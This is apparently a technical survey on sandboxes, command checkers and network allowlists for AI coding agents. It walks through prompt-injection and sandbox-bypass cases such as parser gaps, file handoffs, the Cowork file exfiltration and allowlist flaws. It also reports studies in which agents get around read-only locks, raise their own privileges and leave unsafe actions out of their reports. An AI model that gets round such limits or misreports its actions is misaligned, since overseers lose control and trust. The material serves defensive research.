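Claude Code's check of command text has become elaborate. According to Anthropic, it splits a compound command into parts and applies deny rules to each, including commands nested inside others. It ignores certain wrapper programs, such as one that sets a time limit, so a rule for a command still applies when the command runs inside the wrapper. If a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against the user's file rules. It asks for approval if it can't fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

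Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Other forms of the command can start the same program without matching the rule. Deny rules for files have a similar gap, because a command that searches a whole folder opens every file in it, including denied ones, without naming them.

Asking about unclear commands is a sensible default because a case the developers didn't foresee leads to a prompt instead of a silent failure. It doesn't help when the checker parses a command easily but misjudges it.

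### ParseGap

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) measured how often eight coding agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI but not Claude Code or Cursor, misjudge shell commands. Each agent interprets a command with its own parser and, if it approves the command, passes the original text to the shell. The shell then parses that text again and may interpret it differently.

ParseGap gives each command to the vendor's unmodified checker and also runs it in Bash, a widely used shell, inside an isolated container. It records which programs start and which files change. Let Eff(s, σ) be the effects of running command s when the system is in state σ, and F the set of effects the policy forbids. A checker commits a violation on s if:

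*Eff(s, σ) contains at least one member of F, and the checker allows s.*

Only commands that actually have a forbidden effect count, so broken attacks can't inflate a checker's score. The six test sets contained 4,174 such commands, 33 of them from public advisories.

Li found 17 separate root causes and sorted the violations by where the checker's decision and the actual result parted.

| Boundary | What went wrong | Root causes |
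|---|---|---|
| Parse | The checker and the shell divided the text into different commands | 7 |
| Utility | They agreed on the commands, but an allowed program's arguments, variables or redirected output had a forbidden effect | 5 |
| Confinement | The command had an effect that the user's chosen sandbox would have prevented | 1 |
| Outside the three boundaries | Rule precedence, a danger classifier and permissive defaults | 4 |

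Many programs for inspecting files can also save their output to a file or start another program, so a checker that approves them by name as read-only approves more than the user intended. In 55 test cases built from such programs, each of the eight checkers allowed between 9 and 47. Better parsing would not have fixed this. An early version of ShellPlan, the defense Li proposes, still allowed 32 of the 55 before it had rules for each program's arguments.

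The confinement failure shows why approving a command and sandboxing it should be separate decisions. One product's read-only sandbox prevented lasting changes in all 55 cases when tested alone. When the user had also allowed certain inspection commands, 39 of the 55 cases resulted in lasting changes, because approving a command also removed the sandbox.

Stricter checkers interrupted more harmless commands. On a set of ordinary commands, four checkers interrupted fewer than 4% of the harmless read-only commands but let through between 12 and 53 of the 316 that were not read-only. A fifth, tested without the matching policy, interrupted no harmless commands and let through 219 of the 316. Two others let through only 2 of the 316 but interrupted 17% and 23% of the harmless commands.

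Li then ran the complete products with two current models. All 16 combinations of agent and model produced a forbidden effect, 14 under rules the user had configured and 2 under a permissive default. The prompts asked for the test commands directly, so these trials show that the effects are possible but don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. In a smaller test on two of the products, the request came from text planted in a project file, and 12 of 18 trials produced the forbidden effect.

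The study did not count reading a file outside the workspace as a violation. Its figures cover writes and program launches, so they do not show how often a checker would let an agent read a secrets file. Li reported the new defects to the developers on November 22, 2026, and gave them 90 days to make repairs before the details become public.

Li counted 171 public advisories about ways around shell approval from July 2025 through October 2026. OpenClaw accounts for 113 of them. The other 58, more than three a month, concern ten better-known agents, including Claude Code and Cursor. A project that publishes an advisory for every small fix will have a high count, so the totals are a poor guide to which agent is safest.

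### Limits that child processes inherit

A restriction on a process covers its child processes only if they inherit the restriction and can't remove it. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first prototype at OpenAI that met both conditions for file writes but not for network access.

For file writes, the prototype created an artificial identity and gave it write permission on the workspace. Each command ran with a restricted token, a Windows object that records what a process may do. A write succeeded only if both the user and one of the identities listed in the token had permission for it. Child processes ran under the same restrictions.

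The developers first tried to restrict network access without asking for administrator rights, which ruled out the Windows firewall. They set environment variables that sent network traffic to a dead address, and arranged for Windows to find harmless stand-ins for some commands before the real programs. Child processes inherited these settings, but any program could ignore them and open a connection itself. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". The final design runs commands under separate Windows accounts and has the firewall block one of them, so a program can't get around the limit by ignoring a variable. Setup now requires administrator rights.

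If a sandbox's boundary is in the wrong place, child processes inherit the mistake. In the working-directory flaw that Cursor fixed in version 3.0, the sandbox let a command write in its working directory, and the agent could influence which directory that was. The operating system therefore enforced a boundary that the agent had helped to set. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail* explains that a malicious agent could choose a sensitive location and write files there with the user's privileges.

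Agents can also start other agents, usually to divide up a large task. In Li and colleagues' tests, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, in all 45 runs across three products and three modes. This keeps sub-agents within their parents' limits, but it also gives a sub-agent with a narrow job, such as summarizing a web page, all of its parent's access unless someone restricts it further.

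### Environment variables

When a command begins with a program's name, such as git, the shell searches the folders listed in the environment variable PATH, in order, and runs the first match. In the notation used for denylists, PATH belongs to the state s. Changing it can therefore change res(git, s), the object that the name leads to, without altering any file.

Other variables tell a program where to read its settings, which code to load or which helper program to start. Changing one alters how the program behaves, even though the command looks the same and starts the same program. A check that examines commands one at a time can miss this, because one command changes the variable and a later one runs with the new value.

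Before version 2.3, Cursor had a flaw in the mode that let its agent run allowlisted commands without asking. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* states that certain shell built-ins could run without being on the list and without approval. Built-ins are commands that the shell carries out itself instead of starting a separate program, and some of them change environment variables. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent run these built-ins and so alter how trusted commands behaved.

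According to Docker, which offers its own sandboxes for agents, the attack worked even with an empty allowlist. The user might then see an accurate prompt for a familiar command and approve it without knowing that an earlier step had changed what the command would do. In GhostApproval the prompt named the wrong file, but here resolving the paths in the prompt would not have revealed the problem.

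Pillar Security reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor fixed it in January 2026 by requiring approval for anything its parser can't classify. Cursor's documentation now describes the allowlist as best-effort. Pillar argued that developers should abandon command allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. This is a fair objection to treating an allowlist as the main barrier, but it goes too far if it means giving up approval altogether, since an isolated agent may still hold credentials or have a writable copy of the user's project.

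Claude Code takes a narrower precaution by prompting the user in manual mode when a command changes PATH or certain other special variables, even if the rest of the command is read-only. Its deny rules apply whatever variables are set at the start of a command, but its allow rules apply only if those variables are on a list of safe ones.

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors, runs helper programs called hooks while a container starts. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the toolkit did not restrict environment variables before starting a hook. An attacker who could already run code with few privileges could use this to run code on the host.

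INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) classifies a flaw in the toolkit's hooks as an untrusted search path, meaning a program looks for something it needs in a place an attacker can influence. Both advisories cite the same NVIDIA bulletin and describe code running with elevated privileges through a hook, so they very probably concern the same flaw. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists versions up to 1.17.7 as affected, though those before 1.17.5 are affected only under a narrower condition.

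The flaw has a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.0, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates it "important" instead of "critical" because an attacker needs local access. In the Codex prototype, an untrusted child process could ignore the variables its parent had set. The NVIDIA hook had the opposite problem because it was a privileged program that accepted variables it should not have trusted. Such a program should start with a clean environment and accept only the variables it needs.

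Environment variables can also expose a secret that a file rule protects, since a rule about .env doesn't cover the copy that programs load into their environment. Li and colleagues found that under Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a process could read the environment of another process belonging to the same user. When they asked a real model to read a secret there, it printed the secret in all five runs with Codex and four of five with Claude Code, but masked the value in every run with Gemini CLI. All three products used the same model and none prevented the read, so the masking came from the model's behavior and was not a limit the user could rely on.

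### Handoffs to programs outside the sandbox

A sandbox covers an agent's commands and their child processes, but other programs on the computer read the same project. A code editor may run a project's tasks when it opens the folder, and Git runs the project's hooks. In a handoff, an agent writes a file within its limits, and a program outside the sandbox later runs the file or follows instructions in it. The outside program isn't a descendant of the agent's process, so it doesn't inherit the sandbox's restrictions.

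*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) introduces seven findings about Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity that Pillar Security published in July. In almost every case, the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

| Product | How the limit failed | Handoff through a file? | Status on July 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python extension ran a program the agent had changed | Yes | Fixed |
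| Cursor | A Git extension obeyed settings that path rules had missed | Yes | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran commands from a settings file in the workspace | Yes | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | A program outside the sandbox obeyed project settings | Yes | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
| Antigravity | The sandbox used a denylist with gaps | No | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
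| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A privileged background service did work for the agent | No | Fixed |
| Codex | An approved command could do more than its name suggested | No | Fixed in 0.95.0 |

Four of the seven are handoffs through a file. The background service is similar because it also ran outside the sandbox with more access than the agent, but the agent sent it requests directly. The Codex finding resembles ParseGap's utility class. Google lowered the severity of both Antigravity reports because it considered the attacks hard to carry out.

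The program outside the sandbox can be an ordinary editor extension. Python projects often keep their own copy of the interpreter in the workspace, and an editor extension runs it to check the project's Python version. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* states that on macOS, a sandboxed agent could replace this interpreter to get its own commands run outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 3.1.2.

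The settings-file case involved hooks, which are commands that run at set points in an agent's work. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), Cursor could run hook commands defined in the workspace without asking the user specifically about them. These commands ran when the agent finished its turn and could run again in later turns.

### Whether a handoff is a path bypass

A handoff, in which an agent writes a file that another program later acts on, is a different failure from a path bypass. If every file had exactly one name that never changed, the symlink, hard link and race flaws described earlier could not occur, but an agent could still write a settings file that an editor later applied. The file's proper path would be inside the workspace, so checks on either its path or its identity would approve the write.

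The editor resembles Hardy's confused deputy because it uses the user's permissions to carry out the agent's instructions, without distinguishing them from the user's own. Pillar Security's *The hook was already in the workspace* therefore argues that developers have to ask not only whether an agent can write a file, but also whether anything outside the sandbox will later trust the file enough to run it.

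The obvious way to prevent handoffs is with more path rules, which list the files that control other programs and forbid the agent to change them. Pillar Security's *The sandbox let me edit a venv and something else ran it* advises against treating the Python case as a "path-blocklist problem". It proposes turning off the automatic search for interpreters, or denying the sandbox permission to create or change the files that make up a Python environment. Turning off the search removes the handoff. Denying permission still relies on a denylist, but the operating system can enforce it on every process in the sandbox.

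A handoff and an alias can combine in one flaw, as happened with Cursor and Git. According to a February 2026 record in VulDB, a vulnerability database, an agent in Cursor before version 2.5 could write to poorly protected Git settings, including hooks that Git would later run outside the sandbox. The July series then reported that path-based rules could still miss Git's settings, because Git does not require its folder to be called .git. Cursor patched that as well. A rule that covered the folder under every name would have closed this route, but it would not have addressed the Python extension.

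No agent developer can list all such files, because the programs that act on them vary with each user's editor and extensions. Forbidding an agent to touch any of them would also block work people ask for, such as changing how a project builds. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking the user before an agent creates or changes automation that runs on the host, running helper programs under the agent's own limits where possible, and recording which files the agent wrote. Pillar sells a product that monitors these handoffs, so it has a commercial interest in the last suggestion. Still, an editor could use the record to treat a settings file written by the agent differently from one written by the user.

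## Rules about web addresses

A sandbox can limit an agent's network connections as well as its files, usually with a list of host names the agent may connect to. Such a list can fail in the same way as a list of paths, because a web address is also a name, but the user cares about which machine answers and what it does with the request.

### The parts of a web address

The security company Claroty divides a web address, or URL, into five parts: scheme, authority, path, query and fragment. The authority consists of a host and sometimes a port. The table shows the parts of https://maps.example.com:443/routes/london?day=monday, which has no fragment.

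| Part | In the example | What it decides | Does a typical rule read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | https | The protocol the two computers use | Sometimes |
| Host | maps.example.com | Which machine receives the request | Yes |
| Port | 443 | Which program on that machine answers | Sometimes |
| Path | /routes/london | What the program returns or does | Rarely |
| Query | day=monday | Details for the program to use | Rarely |

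Before connecting to a host, a program looks up the host's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a worldwide directory, to get its numeric IP address. DNS links names to hosts as folders link names to files. In the notation used for denylists, DNS records are part of the state s, because changing a record makes the same name lead to a different machine.

A request also contains data outside the URL, such as a file to upload or a key that identifies the sender's account. Most rules don't check this data, so they can restrict where a request goes but not what it does there. One reason they don't check it is that web encryption hides it, along with the URL's path and query, from a proxy (a program that relays traffic) unless the proxy decrypts the request.

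### Two readings of one address

Often, one program checks a web address and another connects to it. Each must identify which part of the address is the host. If they identify different hosts, the first program approves one and the second connects to the other.

Orange Tsai described this problem in *A New Era of SSRF*, a 2017 talk at the Black Hat security conference. Tsai found flaws in the built-in libraries of Python, PHP, Java and other languages, and traced them to inconsistencies between the code that parses URLs and the code that requests them. Claroty and Snyk later compared 16 URL parsers and sorted their disagreements into five classes, including missing schemes, irregular slashes and encoded characters. They also found eight vulnerabilities in web software.

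Claroty gives the example of Log4j, a logging library for Java programs. A flaw disclosed in December 2021 let attackers make the library load code from a server of their choice. One early fix allowed lookups only on listed hosts, by default just the local machine. But the library used one parser to check an address and another to connect, and the two could extract different hosts from the same address. On some systems, mainly macOS, an address could therefore pass the check as the local machine but connect the library to an attacker's server.

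Part of the trouble is that URLs have two standards. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data transfer tool curl, points out in *Don't mix URL parsers* (2022) that they conflict and that several programs follow neither. *Parsing Millions of URLs per Second* (2023) describes a parser that fully supports one of them, the WHATWG specification, but even a faultless parser can interpret a URL differently from a program that follows the other standard. Stenberg recommends using the same parser to check a URL and to fetch it. Since 2018, programs that use curl's library for transfers have been able to check URLs with its parser too.

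Enforcing a rule that permits only part of a site also requires interpreting the URL's path, which can have several equivalent spellings. A character can appear as itself or as a numeric code, and programs differ in when they decode it. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025) gives an example involving a cache, a server that keeps copies of pages for reuse. The cache and the site's main server interpret an encoded character differently, so the main server returns a private account page and the cache stores it where an attacker can fetch it. Microsoft's IIS had a similar fault because it validated names before decoding them, but Microsoft could fix that within one program. On the web, the two programs may run on computers with different owners, and an agent's user can't make them agree.

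### Redirects and internal machines

A redirect is a reply from a server that sends the program to another address. It resembles a symlink, and a rule that checks only the first address misses the destination. AiNews reports that OpenAI considers lists of trusted sites insufficient for agents because many reputable sites use redirects. *SSRF vs. Developers* (Wessels, Koch and colleagues, 2024) recommends either refusing redirects or repeating the check at each one.

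A host name can also point to a machine inside a private network. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker induces a server to send a request to a machine that the server can reach but the attacker can't. One target is a cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine gets its configuration and sometimes its credentials. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) explains how an attacker can do this through a language model. The attacker plants text that causes the model to pass a URL to a tool, and the tool sends the request from inside the network.

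*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, cites an industry analysis in which up to 30% of tested servers were vulnerable to request forgery. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a coding agent that asked the user before fetching an address but did not check whether the address was internal. The agent's prompt was accurate, but it helped only users who could recognize an internal address.

An ordinary-looking host name can lead to an internal machine because the owner of the name chooses its DNS record. A program can look up the IP address and refuse internal ones, but the owner may change the record before the program connects. This check-to-use race is called DNS rebinding. Wessels and colleagues recommend looking up the name once, checking the IP address, and connecting to that address. They consider this the only reliable protection for internal machines when a service must accept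 a wide range of addresses. As with a file descriptor, the program uses the same thing it checked.

A denylist of internal addresses works only if the developer knows which addresses the network uses. For example, a program that blocks the usual local addresses may still reach a cloud provider's metadata service after someone moves the program to that provider.

Few developers had adopted these defenses. Wessels and colleagues analyzed 27,078 open-source PHP projects and found 141 in which outside input controlled the important parts of an address that the server then requested. More than half of these had no defense. Three used an existing secure method for such requests, and only two of the others had robust protection against techniques such as DNS rebinding. The search kept only direct flows from input to request, so it probably missed other vulnerable projects.

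OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks risks to web applications, listed request forgery tenth in 2021. According to SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10*, the 2025 revision merged it into broken access control, which ranks first.

Blocking internal addresses does not stop an agent from sending the user's files to a stranger's server on the public internet. Developers use allowlists of hosts to prevent that, and Claude Code's allowlists have failed in three ways.

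### Three flaws in Claude Code's allowlists

Claude Code's web-fetching tool could retrieve pages from certain trusted sites without asking. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) explains that the tool checked whether an address started with the name of a trusted site. But the owner of example.com controls every name that ends in .example.com, so an attacker could register a domain and put a trusted name at the front. This is the /work/app-old error again, with the added difficulty that a host name, unlike a path, has its most general part on the right.

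Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111. A later version, 1.0.120, was available by October 3, 2025, so the advisory, which appeared on February 3, 2026, came at least four months after the fix.

The second flaw was in sandbox-runtime, the library that applies Claude Code's sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) states that the library did not properly enforce the network sandbox if the policy contained no allowed domains. An empty allowlist should block every site, but here it removed the restriction, so a user who allowed one site had more protection than a user who allowed none. The failure caused no error that a user might notice.

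Version 0.0.16 of the library fixed this, and Claude Code received the fix on November 26, 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. The advisory followed on December 4. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives a CVSS 4.0 score of only 1.8. GitLab's CVSS 3.1 score of 2.3 assumes an attacker who already has high privileges, which fits poorly with an agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its user's privileges. A user who had blocked all connections was relying on the block to hold even if the agent followed planted instructions.

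The third flaw affected the proxy that handles the sandbox's outgoing traffic. The researcher Aonan Guan found that the proxy and the operating system could read the same host name differently. The proxy approved the connection because the name ended in a permitted domain, but the operating system read only the first part of the name and connected to a different host. This proxy checked all outgoing traffic, whereas a program could ignore the environment variables in OpenAI's early Windows prototype.

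Sharing a URL parser might not have prevented this, because the operating system was the last program to interpret the name. A safer proxy would reject any host name with invalid characters before comparing it with the list.

Guan and Anthropic disagree about when the flaw was fixed. Guan says it lasted from the sandbox's general release on October 20, 2025 until version 2.1.90 in April 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found the problem itself, published the fix on March 27 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on March 31, three days before Guan's report. By both accounts, the flaw lasted more than five months and version 2.1.90 includes the fix.

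Guan's complaint about disclosure is more serious than the dispute over dates. Anthropic assigned no CVE number to the proxy flaw and did not mention it in the release notes. It filed the empty-allowlist flaw against a library that many Claude Code users had never heard of. A company that relied on either limit therefore had little reason to check whether data had left while the limit was not working.

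### The Claude Cowork case

In the Claude Cowork case, the proxy read the host correctly and connected to the host it had approved, but the user's files still reached an attacker.

Cowork's virtual machine blocks connections to most domains. It has to permit api.anthropic.com, the address programs use to reach Anthropic's models, because Cowork cannot work without it. Any Anthropic customer can also store files in their account through this address. Anthropic describes an attack in which a file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy let the request through because it went to a permitted host.

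The weakness predated Cowork. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by Johann Rehberger, describes it in the tool that runs code for Claude's chat service. The tool's default network setting, labeled "Package managers only", also allowed connections to Anthropic's address. Rehberger reported the problem on October 25, 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security program. Five days later, it acknowledged that such reports were in scope and that it should not have closed this one.

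Cowork still had the weakness when it launched in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack, and Willison (2026) summarized it on January 14 under the same title. The user never saw a request for approval. PromptArmor showed the main attack with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in another scenario Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better, also sent files out through the same weakness. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

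Anthropic fixed this by adding a second check inside the virtual machine. A proxy there reads each request to Anthropic's address and passes it on only if it carries the token issued for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers (extra instructions attached to a request) that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic could not put this check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program.

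In October, Rehberger had proposed much the same remedy: letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic therefore had a workable design before Cowork launched. Its article calls the case a "risk we missed", a description that fits the original design better than the months after Rehberger's report.

### What an allowlisted domain permits

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. Allowing a domain lets an attacker use every function reachable through it.

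The point can be stated as a condition. Let host(r) be the host in request r, and eff(r, s) the effect of sending r when the system is in state s. The state now includes DNS records and the software and accounts of remote services. A list H of permitted hosts protects the user only if:

*for every request r and every reachable state s, if host(r) is in H, then the user would accept eff(r, s).*

In the Cowork attack, host(r) was in H, but the request put the user's files in a stranger's account. A more accurate list of hosts could not have helped, because the harmless requests went to the same host.

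Anthropic's conclusion is right for a rule that checks only the host. But what an agent can do at a domain also depends on whose account it can use. If a company's internal server accepts only the company's own keys, an outside attacker has no account there to receive the files. A service where anyone can open an account is much riskier, and programmers often need such services. Rehberger warned that other domains on the default list might allow similar leaks.

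The repair also shows that a user can permit a domain without permitting everything it offers. The session token is closer to a capability in Hardy's sense than the allowlist entry was, because it identifies one account and authorizes its use. The entry only identified a host, and the attacker's key supplied the authority over an account. The repair requires a proxy that can decrypt the traffic and is programmed for the way the particular service identifies accounts, so a repair for one service doesn't automatically cover another. Some designs go further and have the proxy make requests on the agent's behalf.

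An agent limited to reading web pages can still leak private data through the addresses it requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a request sends the site the full URL, which sites commonly log. In an example on OpenAI's help pages, a link to a car search reveals to the search company that the user lives in London. An agent following planted instructions could put something more private in an address, and the site would receive it even if the page did not exist.

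OpenAI also describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. This suits a tool that opens links, because the harness has the complete address before the request is sent. But a program that an agent starts from the shell builds its own requests, so a check in the harness misses them, as it misses the files the program opens.

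### Where the comparison with files breaks down

The remedies for file paths also work fairly well for the steps that lead to a machine. A program can compare whole parts of a name, check the target of each redirect, and keep using the IP address it has checked. But the user's own operating system turns a path into a file, whereas the owner of a domain controls its DNS records. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore change where the name leads without touching the user's computer.

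A remote service also has no equivalent of a file number. Several sites can share one IP address, and a large site may use many that change often, so a rule based on IP addresses can permit unrelated sites or block the right one. Web encryption relies on certificates, which show that a server is entitled to use a particular host name. Although a file's name is a poor guide to its identity, a host name backed by a certificate is often the best available evidence of who is answering. It doesn't show what the service will do.

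The service at a web address can change even if its name, certificate and IP address all stay the same. Anthropic contrasts a tool installed on the user's computer, whose code the user can read and keep at a fixed version, with a remote tool, whose operator can alter it at any time after the user has approved it. A program can detect edits to a local script by comparing it with an earlier copy, but the user of a remote service has no copy of its code to compare. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and advises people to try any others on fake data first, but a trial shows only how the service behaved at the time.

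## Whether agents find other routes unprompted

In most of the cases so far, an attacker planted instructions or prepared the files. An agent may also get past a limit on its own because the limit keeps it from finishing a task. Published rates of this behavior range from 0 to 100%, largely because researchers counted different things under similar names.

### What counts as unprompted

A run counts as an unprompted workaround only if four things are true:

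- A limit forbade what the agent ended up doing.
- The text the model was working from stated that limit before the agent acted.
- The agent took, or tried to take, another route to the forbidden result.
- Neither the user nor planted text had asked for such a route.

Whether an agent "knew" of a limit depends on what was in its context. A log can show this, so nobody has to decide what the model believes.

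Four situations can look alike in a log, because in each of them one route fails and the agent takes another.

| Situation | Who asked for another route? | Was the limit in the agent's working text? | Unprompted workaround? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the agent to find a way | The user | Often | No |
| The agent follows planted text | An outsider | Sometimes | No |
| The agent meets an unexplained error and tries something else | Nobody | No | No |
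| The agent knowingly passes a stated limit | Nobody | Yes | Yes |

A user or harness may tell an agent to keep going until the task is done, without mentioning any limit. If the agent then works around a limit, the workaround still counts as unprompted, since the instruction didn't ask for it. But it is weaker evidence of what the model does on its own, because the instruction contributed to the result.

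In some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the harness dropped a stated limit when it condensed a long session. If an agent then crosses that limit, the fault lies with the harness, because the limit is no longer in the agent's context.

A file may be read-only because someone locked it on purpose or because a program left it that way by accident, and the agent gets the same error message in both cases. If no instruction forbids changing the file, unlocking it should be classed as a response to an unexplained error. If the agent then finds another protection, of a kind that rarely arises by accident, it has better reason to stop and ask, although nobody has stated a limit.

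Suppose a rule forbids editing one file, and the agent makes the change in a different file it is allowed to edit. The agent obeyed if the user wanted to keep the first file intact, but it got around the rule if the user wanted the program to go on behaving as before. A rule that gives only the file's name doesn't make clear which the user meant.

An agent that proposes lifting a limit and waits for an answer has not passed it.

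Much of the research concerns a broader category than workarounds. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) uses "overeager" for an agent that finishes a harmless task but also takes unnecessary actions the user never authorized. An agent that cleans up files nobody mentioned is overeager, but it has not worked around a limit.

### Errors that nobody has explained

Agents often try something else when an action fails for no stated reason. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in containers that simulated everyday faults, such as missing files, dead web links and files the agent lacked permission to read, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault (65%), the paper recorded at least one unsafe behavior of medium or high severity, such as searching unrelated folders or weakening a security setting. The same method flagged only one behavior that serious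 in 406 successful runs without faults.

The agent system running the model made a large difference. In one scenario, GPT-5 had to summarize a file it could not read, on a machine where any user could take administrator rights without a password. Jha and colleagues recorded the agent raising its own privileges, or trying to, in 14 of 18 runs under Magentic-One and 1 of 18 under the HAL Generalist Agent.

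Few of these runs would meet the definition of an unprompted workaround, because the agents encountered a fault rather than a stated rule. The runs are still a problem for the user because the agents omitted about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviors from their final reports.

Agents get around locks on files even more often. In *Door's Locked, Try the Window*, Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer (2026) gave agents eight tasks on the code of FastAPI, a Python web framework, with certain files set to read-only. When the locked file was part of the program, Claude Opus 4.6 got around the lock in 100% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 99% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 89%. When it was a test file, the rates were 40%, 94% and 66%. The Claude rates may be lower for test files because a locked test looks more like a deliberate safeguard, since an agent could cheat by changing it. The wording of the prompt also affected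 how often agents got around the locks.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) studied limits that agents could not easily get around. They ran 12 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, at three policy levels. The first had no restrictions, the second removed administrator rights, and the strictest also made most of the filesystem read-only and allowed connections only to a fixed list of sites. The operating system enforced these policies on every child process, and the agents learned of a limit only when an action failed.

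Under the strictest policy, about a third of the trials with complete records (675 of 2,051) met at least one block. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 denied connections, compared with 1.4 denials in trials that hit a limit on privileges. Nobody had told the agents about the policy, so retrying was not defiance. If installation programs repeated failed downloads automatically, the 10.5 average overstates how often the models chose to try again.

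Agents seldom gave up. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable under the strictest policy, the results changed as follows:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

"Stopped early" covers only failed runs that were among the shortest tenth for their task. An agent that worked for an hour and then reported that it was blocked would count as having a wrong solution, so the table probably understates how often agents stopped and reported a block.

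Rerouting was often legitimate. For a closer look at two tasks, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times on each under the strictest policy. They attributed 97% of the added cost to the agent building a replacement for whatever the policy had blocked, such as by compiling a tool from source code. The policy forbade certain connections but not the tool itself, so an agent that built the tool from permitted material stayed within the limit. The 97% figure covers one agent on two tasks and is not a general rate of workarounds.

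### What happens when the limit is stated

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, come closest to testing the full definition, because they ran the same situations with and without a written rule. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions from public projects and cut each one partway through. The model under test then continued the work, while a second model played the user and simulated the results of the agent's tool calls. In one scenario, the task required changing a file, but the agent's attempt failed because the file was read-only.

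GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 each tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs when they had no rule about read-only files. Lim and Neo then added a project instruction telling agents not to edit these files or change their permissions.

| Model | Runs that tried to get around the lock, with the rule stated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 100 |
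| Kimi K3 | 13 of 100 |

For two of the three models, one written rule removed nearly all of the behavior. But zero cases in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, which would matter to a company running thousands of sessions a day.

Kimi K3's 13 runs are the best evidence of unprompted workarounds in the full sense. In one, the model called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and then reasoned, "I need to work around it." In another, less clear run, the model changed the file's permissions, reread the rule, and then made its edit in a permitted file instead. Changing the permissions broke the rule, but the final edit complied with its wording.

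One limit of these results is that a model invented every tool result, so no real file was at stake. Still, the high rates in runs without a rule are consistent with those Agrawal and colleagues measured in the real Claude Code and Codex programs. The three models were also continuing work that a Claude model had begun, which may have affected their behavior. A human checker reviewed ten of the locked-file runs and agreed with the automated judge on all eight whose transcripts were clear enough to decide.

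*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs in which a written limit also had a large effect. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent was authorized to do, and in 17.1% when it didn't. The survey suggests that the agent was responding to the statement about its authority rather than working out the boundaries from the task. If so, users can't rely on agents to infer a limit they haven't written down.

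### The refused endpoint

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a rules file together with a gate. The rules file contains project instructions that agents read when they start, and the gate blocks and logs forbidden requests. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) each faced several boundaries in small test projects. Dhuri had switched off permission prompts, so the results show what the agents did without that control.

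In the refused-endpoint case, the approved address for a job returned a "forbidden" error. The project's documentation described an older address that would have worked, but marked it "do not use". Each of the three agents worked through five projects in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Gate in place? | Stopped and reported the refusal | Tried the forbidden address |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules file | Yes | 15 of 15 | 1 of 15, blocked |
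| Rules file | Yes | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Neutral file without rules | No | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15, accepted |

Both attempts came from OpenCode. In the blocked case, the agent also stopped and reported the refusal. In the other, it described its request as a check and said it had not used the address for the job. Claude Code and Codex stopped and reported in all 30 of their runs.

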